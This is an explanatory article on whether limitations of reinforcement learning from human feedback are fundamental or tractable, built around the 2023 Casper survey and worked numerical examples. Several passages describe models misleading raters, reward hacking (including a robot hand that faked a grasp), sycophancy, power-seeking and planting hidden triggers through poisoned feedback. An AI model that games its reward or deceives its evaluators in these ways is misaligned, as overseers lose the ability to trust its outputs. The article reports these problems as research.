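# What makes a limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback fundamental rather than tractable

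## What is RLHF, and why does it matter whether a flaw in it is fundamental?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and engineers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. They use RLHF when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

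RLHF in its current form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and OpenAI credited it when announcing ChatGPT. By 2023 it was the main way of preparing a chatbot for release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides its flaws into tractable ones, which better practice could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a different method could overcome. Whether that division is sound depends a good deal on how RLHF works.

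### Training a chatbot on pairs of answers

Before RLHF, a language model learns to continue text from the web. At this stage it is called a base model, and it doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large base model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then drifts off to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. So developers usually fine-tune the model on example questions and answers until it reliably replies to what the user asked, and then apply RLHF.

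The first step is to collect human judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic did this for an assistant it built that year. Workers from two online job platforms typed messages to the model and saw two possible replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Suppose a worker asks why a loaf of sourdough won't rise. Reply A suggests two likely causes and a way to test for each, while reply B says warmly that baking takes patience. The worker picks A, and the dataset gains one row containing the question, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first two rounds of collection yielded about 140,000 comparisons,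 roughly four per conversation.

Next comes the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on the end, so that it reads a question and a reply and outputs a single number. Fitting it requires some rule that connects numbers to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann choice. It treats every reply as having a hidden strength and treats people's choices as noisy readings of that strength. If the replies have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

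$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand form is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five to every score changes no predictions, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

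Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to shrink, is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If the model scores the sourdough reply A two points above B, the loss is about 0.13. If it wrongly scores A two points below B, the loss is about 2.13, and training makes a larger correction.

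The formula is a testable assumption about people. Bai and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with the choices in held-out data. The two matched very closely for a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, while one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident. The S-curve therefore describes these workers' choices fairly well, at least for replies like those in the training data.

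In the last step the chatbot itself changes. It writes replies to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot at this stage is the "policy", the rule that determines which reply comes out. Left to chase the score alone, language models often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well, so the objective includes a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

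$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes the replies that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026, and derives the policy that would be best under it:

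$$\pi_{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the ideal policy is the starting model, reweighted by exponentiated reward. Suppose the chatbot can give only the two sourdough replies, it starts out giving the useful one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the useful one a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the share of useful replies rises to 40%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 93%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share approaches 100% however small the difference in score, so even a weak preference in the reward model can lead the chatbot to give the same reply every time.

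In practice the penalty can be weak. Bai and colleagues set the constant at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. They suspected it might be unnecessary. Their chatbot presumably stayed near its starting point mostly because training stopped.

### Where judgment, the single number and the sample come in

In the basic recipe, human judgment enters only at the first step. Casper and colleagues write the usual model of it as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where the feedback $y_i$ depends on a human $\mathcal{H}$, the example $x_i$ that the human sees, and random noise $\epsilon_i$. The model assumes that the human's desires fit some reward function. In the Anthropic project, the researchers gave workers fairly light instructions, telling them that lying isn't helpful but otherwise letting them apply their own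 sense of "helpful". At one stage, about twenty people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The reward model then took the workers' place, doing the scoring in the final training, which drew on about 506,000 questions, 369,000 of them written by a language model. It had learned to predict which of two texts a worker would pick after reading them on a screen. That choice is a measurable proxy for whether the reply did the user any good.

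The reward model reduces a worker's judgment of a reply to a single number. A worker may have found reply A clear, a bit patronising and right about the flour, but the model gives it one score. Reinforcement learning in this form needs a single score because the algorithm has to determine which of two replies to make more likely. Some information is lost even earlier. Anthropic's rating interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. They also collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the mixture to give one score for both.

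The reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, as many as the budget allowed. This limit matters again, arguably more, in the final step, because the chatbot is then moving towards replies that score higher than most of those the workers saw. Bai and colleagues responded by putting newer versions of the chatbot in front of workers about once a week and adding 22,000 new comparisons. They also ran a controlled test with two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, and the other was an even mixture that included replies from the improved versions. Workers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture, so which comparisons a developer collects matters as well as how many.

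These three sources of trouble can be hard to tell apart from a chatbot's answers alone. Suppose the chatbot gives a fluent but wrong answer about yeast. Perhaps the workers couldn't tell that such answers were wrong. Perhaps they could, but warmth outweighed accuracy when both were combined into a single score. Or perhaps nobody ever compared two answers about yeast, so the reward model had to extrapolate. The fixes for these problems have little in common.

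### Feedback training in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's account, developers first fine-tune on example answers, then train on preferences, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Some skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimization, has the same objective. Developers of recent large models add a stage in which they use several specialist models to train a single final one.

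AI models now also do much of the judging, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of one from a strong AI model at under a cent. An early version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks the reply that better fits a principle from a written list, and training then proceeds as before. The newer version uses a rubric, a set of written criteria for one particular question. Lambert shows a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It begins with a strict requirement of exactly five artifacts and ends with softer points about style.

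In *APTER* (2026), an AI judge scores a reply on each criterion in an expert-grounded rubric, but one of the training methods still combines those scores into a single number, the scalar reward. Machines can also write rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on one generator's rubrics gave better results at every checkpoint than training it on a rival generator's, as measured by expert-written rubrics for health questions. However, the same AI judge did the scoring in training and in the final test, so a blind spot in the judge wouldn't have shown up.

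People are still part of the process, and companies treat good human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but have systematic biases that can surface later in the trained model. People disagree about whether training on an AI judge's scores still counts as RLHF, and the answer affects whether some limitations are labeled fundamental or tractable.

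### What hangs on the label

Workers in the Anthropic project often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking, and evidently they didn't.

If that flaw is tractable, the developer can fix it within the existing pipeline. The developer pays workers for the time it takes to click the links, or has software test them before the reply appears on screen, then refits the reward model and trains the chatbot again. The chatbot should then stop inventing addresses.

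In another version of the example, the links work but lead to technical papers, and a specialist would need a month to judge whether those papers support the reply. Asking the same workers for another 100,000 comparisons would give a more precise estimate of what they find convincing. If nothing done inside RLHF can close the gap, the developer can either avoid RLHF for that purpose or compensate with other safety measures, according to Casper and colleagues. Avoiding it might mean training on results that a program can check, where such results exist. Compensating might mean attacking the model to find failures before release, bringing in outside auditors, inspecting the model's internal workings, or monitoring it in use.

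Casper and colleagues compare layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next should cover. But they concede that many of RLHF's problems also occur elsewhere in machine learning, so a second layer may well have holes in the same places. Calling a flaw fundamental means that a developer needs something other than RLHF to address it, but a suitable method may not exist.

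A developer that mistakes a tractable flaw for a fundamental one pays for safeguards it didn't need, or gives up a cheap method that was nearly good enough. The opposite mistake seems worse, because the developer keeps buying labels and waiting for a fix that can't arrive while people use the flawed chatbot. It may also not notice the mistake, because RLHF trains models to win human approval and, as Casper and colleagues point out, many of its failures will therefore tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. If the developer measures progress mainly by how often people prefer the new version, its scores can keep rising despite the flaw.

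Whether a flaw is fundamental also affects what an outsider can usefully ask. Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose how they chose and trained their raters, what kind of feedback they collected and how they tested the reward model. If a flaw is tractable, an auditor can use these disclosures to check whether the company applied the known remedy. But even a perfect record of rater training gives an auditor little assurance about a fundamental flaw, so the auditor has to ask what protection exists outside RLHF. Casper and colleagues say better practice can ease even fundamental problems but can't fully solve them.

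## How did the 2023 survey sort RLHF's problems?

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, and his colleagues posted their survey in July 2023, revised it that September and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December. Casper and Xander Davies organised and wrote most of it, and another thirty people contributed or advised. Casper said they had reviewed more than 250 papers.

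The survey had an informal forerunner in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an early 2023 forum post that collected many other people's posts and comments. Segerie then joined the survey team. When a reader mentioned the post, the team replied that they had paid attention to it while designing the paper.

The post lists twenty problems. Three are weaknesses of current machine learning, such as mode collapse, in which a model falls back on a narrow range of answers. Five come from the incentives that reinforcement learning creates, four come from the human feedback, and four reflect the worry that training changes a model only on the surface. The last four apply to every known method and concern how to get a very capable AI to pursue a chosen goal, how to keep it open to correction, and how its behaviour would carry over to new and more dangerous situations. Segerie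 wasn't satisfied with this arrangement and wanted to reduce the list to two or three main problems.

Segerie also borrowed a distinction between "vanilla" RLHF, the narrow recipe behind ChatGPT, and RLHF "broadly construed", one part of a larger plan. The twenty problems are flaws in the vanilla recipe that a broader plan would have to address. Segerie guessed that the weaknesses of current machine learning might disappear as models grew, while the incentive problems would probably become more prominent.

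Casper and colleagues kept much of this material but asked whether a problem could be solved without leaving RLHF, rather than whether it would fade as models improve. Segerie estimated that the human data for ChatGPT cost about a million dollars and didn't consider this a significant problem for OpenAI. The survey classifies the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental because any finite budget forces a choice. Segerie and the survey also classify one well-known failure differently. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Segerie listed this under incentives to deceive, whereas Casper and colleagues attribute it to raters seeing too little, a problem they consider tractable.

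### The definition and its missing word

The survey classifies problems as fundamental if "overcoming them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF" and the rest as tractable.

The explanation that follows is evidently missing a "not", which reverses its meaning. Casper and colleagues write that better practice can ease many fundamental problems, and then that these problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". In the next sentence they advise developers to avoid RLHF for such problems or to compensate with other safety measures, which would make little sense if RLHF were enough. The error appears in both the main text and the appendix, and in both the PDF and HTML versions, so file conversion isn't to blame. The survey's closing discussion has the intended meaning, that RLHF cannot fully solve these problems, and Casper wrote the same in a summary published that September.

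Under this definition, a problem can count as fundamental even if RLHF could remove most of it. The classification also depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues require RLHF to include a reward model, so they exclude methods that train a chatbot directly on people's written comments. That rule would also exclude direct preference optimization, although it pursues the same objective. A method outside their definition of RLHF could therefore solve a fundamental problem without being radically different.

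### The 23 problems

The survey groups RLHF's problems by the part of the process where they arise. It labels thirteen tractable and ten fundamental. The table paraphrases each problem and the reason Casper and colleagues give in an appendix for its label. They use "marginal" for close calls.

| Part of RLHF | Problem | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | It is hard to find representative raters and get good feedback from them | Tractable | Developers can study and improve how they select and train raters |
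| Feedback | Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | The same remedy applies |
| Feedback | A single rater can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Feedback | Raters make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and quality checks help, though some mistakes will always remain |
| Feedback | Raters see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes, though making it easy to understand may be hard |
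| Feedback | Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, and superhuman work on complex tasks will exceed it |
| Feedback | Models can mislead raters and so game their judgments | Fundamental | People will always be fallible, especially when the policy is under pressure to win their approval |
| Feedback | Data collection can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Better data curation |
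| Feedback | Cheaper feedback is worse feedback | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort |
| Feedback | Richer types of feedback are less efficient | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to represent with a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly, and rewards may be the wrong format for values |
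| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | "Trivial", and a limit on AI alignment in general |
| Reward model | The reward model can misgeneralize even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover endless possibilities, and real use always differs from training |
| Reward model | Optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Reward hacking remains possible as long as the reward model is imperfect |
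| Reward model | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can run thorough and expensive evaluations |
| Policy | It is hard to optimize policies effectively | Tractable | Advances in reinforcement learning |
| Policy | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) | Robust optimization helps, though guaranteed robustness has proved out of reach in practice |
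| Policy | A policy can fail in use even if every training reward was correct | Fundamental (marginal) | The same reason as for a reward model that misgeneralizes |
| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Fundamental | Power helps agents reach their goals |
| Policy | The base model brings its own biases | Tractable | Better base models |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse | Tractable | Forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen spread of outputs |
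| Joint training | Training the reward model and policy together shifts the data | Tractable | Updating both in step, among other strategies, can reduce the shift |
| Joint training | It is hard to use labels efficiently without the policy overfitting | Tractable | Better training methods |

The fundamental problems are most concentrated in the reward model, where four of the five problems are labeled fundamental, all except the difficulty of evaluating a reward model. Four of the ten feedback problems and two of the six policy problems are also labeled fundamental, but neither of the two joint-training problems is.

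Another appendix to the survey helps explain the pattern. In place of the usual model of feedback, with its single human and random noise, Casper and colleagues propose

$$y_i = f\left(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\ \mathcal{H}_j,\ c_i\right)$$

Here $v$ determines what the rater sees on screen, given the example $x_i$ and the model $\pi_\theta$ that usually produced it. $\mathcal{H}_j$ is one rater from a varied group, and $c_i$ is the context in which that person gives feedback. Separate terms for differences between people and between occasions replace the noise term. A developer can improve $v$ by showing raters more, so the corresponding problem is tractable. The variety of people and contexts corresponds to the two fundamental problems about representing values, because RLHF still has to turn that variety into one reward function.

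### Why thirteen problems count as tractable

Better management of raters and data is the remedy for five of the tractable problems. One is poisoning. When raters talk freely with the model, a malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful replies whenever a certain phrase comes up. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible this is, but expect that careful selection and checking could deal with it. Another problem is how raters are chosen. OpenAI selected raters for their agreement with its researchers' judgments, a policy that may bias the resulting model but that a company can change.

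Evaluating a reward model is hard because developers use one only when they have no true reward to compare it with. They usually train a policy on it and look at what the policy produces. This is slow and noisy, and the people judging the result may share the blind spots of the people who supplied the training data. The problem is labeled tractable only because developers can pay for thorough evaluations.

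The remaining tractable problems mostly call for better engineering. Mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs, is sometimes useful. An assistant that is 90% sure of a "yes" should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. But a user who asks for a hundred fictional doctors may want both men and women among them. Casper and colleagues point to versions of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen distribution of outputs, which would let a developer keep variety where it matters.

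Training the reward model and the policy together can go wrong through a feedback loop. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates replies that open with a compliment. The policy then produces more of them, and replies without compliments gradually disappear from the data. Raters are left with nothing to compare the compliments with, so the error becomes difficult to correct. The stated remedy is to update the reward model and the policy in step, but Casper and colleagues say only that this can "mitigate" the shift in the data, which is weaker than their wording for most other tractable problems.

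### The reasons behind the fundamental label

Two of the ten fundamental problems come from the limits of human judgment. The first is that raters may judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues expect this to get worse as models overtake people, and they conclude that solving it would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does. The second is that raters can be manipulated. The reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy gains by sounding right whenever that is easier than being right. Better training might make raters harder to fool, but training a policy against their judgments also searches for the mistakes they still make.

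Two more problems concern what a reward function can express. The first is that a person's preferences depend on context and change over time, and the raters' data records little of either. Casper and colleagues also doubt the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximizing a single running total. The second is that representing several people is harder than representing one. In the projects they cite, raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard training treats disagreement as noise, so when people really do differ, it favors the majority. Developers can reduce this effect by modelling raters separately or combining their views in more sophisticated ways, but no such method can align one system with groups whose views conflict. This is presumably why Casper and colleagues call the "fundamental" label "trivial" here and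 describe the problem as a limit on alignment in general. They compare it to democracy, which generally fails to satisfy everyone but still tends to be more acceptable than the alternatives.

Another three problems come from finite data and imperfect proxies. There are infinitely many possible questions and replies but any dataset is finite, so many different reward models will fit the same comparisons and disagree on other inputs. The survey applies this argument to the reward model and then, in the same words, to the policy. A policy that was always rewarded correctly in training may still have learned a goal that only correlated with the right one there. The third problem, reward hacking, follows from the reward model being imperfect. The survey claims only that hacking "will always be a possibility", which leaves open how often it happens and how much harm it does.

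Another two fundamental problems are trade-offs that Casper and colleagues regard as unavoidable in practice. The first is between the cost and the quality of the examples. Long conversations tend to fare worse because they take so much effort to collect and judge. The second is between how much information feedback contains and how easily a rater can give it. The usual comparison between two replies is easy to make but reveals little about how strongly the rater prefers one. In the survey's example, raters always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook its merits. B's average value is 4, yet raters choose A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model using the formula described earlier would score A about 0.4 points above B.

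Asking raters for a numerical score would avoid that mistake, but people score inconsistently and find scoring harder than comparing. The quality of corrections to a reply depends on the skill of the person making them. Labels from a fixed list are quick to give, but the list may lack the right one. Comments in ordinary language carry the most information but are hard to turn into a reward. A developer can choose among these or mix them, but more informative feedback generally takes more effort.

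The tenth fundamental problem is power-seeking, which Casper and colleagues justify in one short sentence saying, in effect, that power is useful to agents. Their example is a question-answering chatbot that would have an incentive to influence users so that it could avoid conversations about difficult topics. This reason does not involve human feedback and would apply equally to an agent with a hand-written reward.

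Some behaviours appear under more than one heading. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is listed as an effect of biased raters, a tractable problem. It also appears under models misleading raters and under power-seeking, both fundamental problems. The labels therefore apply to causes, so a developer who sees sycophancy in a chatbot can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the problem is tractable or fundamental.

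### A soft line, and five marginal cases

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft" and mark five of the 23 problems as marginal. They class two of the five as tractable because there are ways to address them, although a complete solution to either looks unlikely. Raters will always make some careless mistakes, but better working conditions and quality checks can address them. Researchers have not managed to guarantee that a policy will withstand realistic attacks, but robust optimization can address them.

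The other three are fundamental, and the doubt about them comes from how much developers can still reduce them. Better modelling can bring a reward function closer to one person's values, and better sampling "can and should" reduce misgeneralization in both the reward model and the policy. The three still count as fundamental because part of each problem would remain however good the modelling or sampling became.

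One of these labels seems to have changed between versions of the survey. The September revision lists as fundamental the problem that a reward model can misgeneralize even if its training data is correct. Another version, which appears to be earlier because it lacks some of the revision's citations, lists the same problem as tractable, with an almost identical paragraph of evidence.

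## What tests can separate a fundamental limitation from a tractable one?

One problem changed labels between versions of the survey, though the paragraph of evidence for it stayed almost the same. Evidence about a flaw can't settle its label without a rule for interpreting that evidence. Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if a method that fixed it would no longer be RLHF, but some of their reasons fit other rules better. One could also ask whether the problem would persist with unlimited resources, whether every other way of training AI on human goals shares it, how far the reward can be optimized before results get worse, or whether the problem can become small enough for the intended use.

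### Random slips and shared mistakes

A simple example shows how these tests differ. Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to answer general-knowledge questions. Raters see two answers, one true and one false, and pick the one they think is true. Each rater picks wrongly on 20% of the pairs, through haste or a misread word, and one rater's slips have no connection with another's. The developer hires three raters for every pair and keeps the majority's choice. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them slip or when all three do:

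$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

A majority vote of three careless raters is wrong on 10.4% of pairs, about half as often as one rater alone. Adding more raters brings the error rate closer to zero, provided each of them is right more often than not.

Now suppose that one pair in ten concerns a common misconception, such as the belief that we lose most of our body heat through the head, and every rater picks the false answer. On the other pairs, the raters still make random errors.

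| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, random slips only | Majority wrong, random slips plus the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

However many raters the developer hires, the right-hand column can't fall below 10%.

Shared mistakes are a practical concern. Casper and colleagues warn that raters' errors can be correlated, for example when instructions lead raters to prefer evasive answers. They also mention common misconceptions and false memories, and they observe that people doing this kind of work increasingly pass it to chatbots. If several raters used the same chatbot, they would share its errors.

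Even when developers don't have several people judge each pair, fitting a reward model to many comparisons has a similar averaging effect. If 80% of raters choose the true answer, the Bradley–Terry formula scores that answer $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, points higher than the other. Random slips shrink this gap without reversing it, but a mistake shared by most raters does reverse it.

### Would the cure still be RLHF?

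Under the survey's test, one working fix that keeps the human feedback, the reward model and the reinforcement learning is enough to prove a problem tractable. Proving a problem fundamental is harder because it takes a general argument that rules out every such fix, including those nobody has thought of yet. The survey's appendix gives brief reasons rather than proofs.

Random slips are clearly tractable by this standard, since RLHF with more raters is still RLHF. The body-heat myth looks tractable too, because the developer could train the raters, give them a reference book or recruit people who know some physiology. But each of these fixes needs somebody who already knows the truth. If the developer is also mistaken and the reference book contains the same error, rearranging the raters won't expose it, and the correction has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an experiment. If raters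 then read the experiment's results, whether the process still counts as ordinary RLHF depends on how one defines RLHF.

### Would it survive unlimited resources?

Under a second rule, a problem is fundamental if it would remain with unlimited data, labour and computing power, whatever the method is called. Otherwise it is a shortage of resources. The best evidence that a problem is fundamental is a mathematical proof. If raters would give the same feedback on every possible comparison in two different situations, no amount of feedback can tell those situations apart. In the example, raters would choose the same answer whether the body-heat claim was true or false, so a million more ratings would not help establish which it is. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind about human preferences.

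The result depends on which resource is assumed to be unlimited. Unlimited labour from the same raters would not remove the 10%, but an unlimited budget might pay for a physiologist to judge every pair. Casper and colleagues write that, for difficult tasks, the information needed to judge an answer may be available in principle, if raters do extensive research, but out of reach in practice. With unlimited labour, raters could judge some of those tasks.

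A developer with unlimited computing power can optimize the chatbot harder against the reward model, which can make the chatbot worse if the reward model is slightly wrong. So the test only makes sense if the developer is free to leave some of the computing power unused.

### Would every other method have it too?

Some problems would remain even if a developer gave up RLHF. To prove that a problem affects every way of training AI on human goals, an argument must address the aim itself and rely on nothing specific to RLHF. The survey's point about groups with conflicting views is one such argument.

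A weaker claim is that no existing method solves the problem. Segerie claims only this about the last four problems in the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*. That claim covers the methods of January 2023, so a new method could overturn it, but a new method couldn't overturn an argument from the aim itself.

A problem can affect every method that learns from people and still be fixable. People make random slips when they write example answers as well as when they compare answers, and averaging reduces the resulting errors in both cases. The body-heat myth affects fewer methods but is harder to remove. People asked to write example answers would repeat it, and a base model would pick it up from web text, but a program that checked answers against measurements would not. The myth is therefore an obstacle to learning from what these people believe, whether through RLHF or another method.

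The survey advises developers to either avoid RLHF or compensate for its fundamental problems with other safeguards. If a problem really is universal, avoiding RLHF doesn't help, so developers can only compensate.

### How much optimization can the reward take?

The tests so far give a yes or a no. Another approach is to measure how hard a developer can push a chatbot towards high scores before its answers start getting worse. Lambert calls the next stage over-optimization, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the chatbot gets worse at what people want from it. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones of the same kind. An over-optimized chatbot can score highly on fresh questions too, because the score no longer matches the goal. In lecture slides, Lambert connects over-optimization to Goodhart's law, the observation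 that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it, and calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer".

A forum commenter quoted in Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* uses this idea to defend RLHF, arguing that it produces rewards that withstand more optimization than traditional hand-written ones, which is progress if we care about resistance to optimization. Segerie illustrates this with a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot trained on it did a less elegant flip.

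But beating a hand-written reward is a fairly easy test. The learned reward also has to hold up under as much optimization as the job needs. Making a chatbot more polite needs little, but training a system to do original research that its raters can't easily check would probably need much more. To prove a problem fundamental in this sense, one would have to show that the reward fails before reaching the amount of optimization the job needs, however good the feedback gets.

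Some evidence suggests that RLHF can break down early. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted, described the reward model as "just a vibe check" and said that RLHF can't run for long before the chatbot learns to game it. He contrasted this with training on an actual objective, such as winning a game, and thought such objectives were very hard to find for open-ended tasks. Developers have since found them for mathematics and code, but these don't help with tasks such as summarising an article.

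The body-heat example shows how much depends on which results a developer watches. Suppose the chatbot initially answers every question correctly on 80% of attempts, and the reward model always scores the raters' preferred answer one point higher. The earlier formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty $\beta$ then gives the following accuracy.

| Drift penalty | Ordinary questions (90%) | Questions with the shared mistake (10%) | All questions |
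|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 92% | 60% | 88% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 99.5% | 7% | 90% |
| $\beta$ close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises to about 90% and stays there, so a developer who looks only at that number may conclude that the reward holds up under optimization pressure. But over the same period, the chatbot has gone from usually right to almost always wrong about body heat.

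The toy chatbot can only choose between two answers, so unlike a real chatbot, which can write anything, it can't find new ones that fool the reward model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable, so a breaking point measured on one chatbot may not hold for its successor.

Stopping early is a partial defence. The developer watches a second measure, such as a fresh round of human comparisons, and stops training when it peaks. But choosing the version that does best on the second measure makes that measure part of the objective. If the same kind of people supply it, they'll approve of the myth again.

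### Is it small enough for the use?

Engineers rarely need to eliminate a problem entirely. Under a tolerance test, a problem is tractable if better practice can reduce it below a limit that suits the use, and fundamental if it can't be reduced that far. The developer has to set the limit first, and then needs evidence about how far the problem can be reduced.

Suppose at most 1% of pairs can have wrong labels. With 13 raters per pair, random slips alone would leave about 0.7% wrong, which is within the limit. A dataset the size of the Anthropic project's, about 140,000 comparisons, would then need 1.8 million judgments. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more each, they would cost at least $1.8 million, which a large company could afford and a small one probably couldn't. The shared mistake would stay at 10% however much the company spent on the same raters. That error rate might be acceptable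 in a quiz app but would be alarming in a service that advises people on treating hypothermia.

Casper and colleagues seem to ask only whether careless mistakes by raters can be reduced to a tolerable level, but they seem to apply a stricter standard to reward models that misgeneralize. Better practice would reduce both problems and eliminate neither. Both could therefore count as tractable for an undemanding use if some remaining error is acceptable, but both would count as fundamental if any remaining error is unacceptable.

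Error rates can also mislead when someone is trying to cause the failure. Casper and colleagues say RLHF seems to improve average performance, but that its effect on worst-case performance is unclear. A chatbot that fails on one question in a million will rarely trouble ordinary users, but an attacker can keep searching until they find such a question. Showing that a chatbot can tolerate such attacks requires evidence of how hard its failures are to find, which an average error rate doesn't provide.

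### Where the tests disagree

The survey labels the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, but almost every rule classifies it differently. With unlimited resources, the trade-off disappears by definition. It also isn't peculiar to RLHF, since careful work on a long conversation takes a person's time whether they are comparing replies or writing them. A developer with enough money to reach the quality it needs can tolerate the trade-off.

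These verdicts are compatible because they bear on different decisions. The unlimited-resources test shows whether raising the labelling budget could help. In the body-heat example it couldn't, as long as the new raters resembled the old ones. A developer deciding whether to abandon RLHF needs to know whether the problem can be fixed within it, and there the body-heat myth looks more hopeful because training the raters might work. Someone who hears only that the problem is "fundamental" can't tell which decision that should affect.

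Statisticians have an older distinction that looks as if it might settle the matter. Suppose a model $\hat{f}$ predicts an outcome $y$ from some inputs $x$. Its expected squared error at a given input splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \hat{f}(x))^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2$$

Bias is how far off the model's predictions would be on average over many possible training sets, and variance is how much they would change from one training set to another. Both are reducible, because a better model or more data can shrink them. The last term, $\sigma^2$, is the variation in the outcome that the inputs can't predict. It is irreducible, because even a perfect model of $y$ given $x$ would have this error.

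This resembles the test of unlimited resources, but it classifies the two kinds of rater error in the example the wrong way round. A reward model predicts raters' choices, and random slips make those choices partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could match a single rater's choice on only 80% of the ordinary pairs. This error is irreducible but does little harm, because the model's best guess on each of those pairs is still the true answer. The shared mistake adds no prediction error, because every rater makes the same choice and the model can learn to predict it exactly.

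Overall, a perfectly fitted reward model would match a rater's choice on 82% of pairs and pick the true answer on 90%. A single rater picks the true answer on only 72%, so the model is more accurate than the raters it learned from. But its agreement with raters is highest, at 100%, on the pairs where every rater is wrong. A developer who looked for weak spots where agreement was low would check those pairs last.

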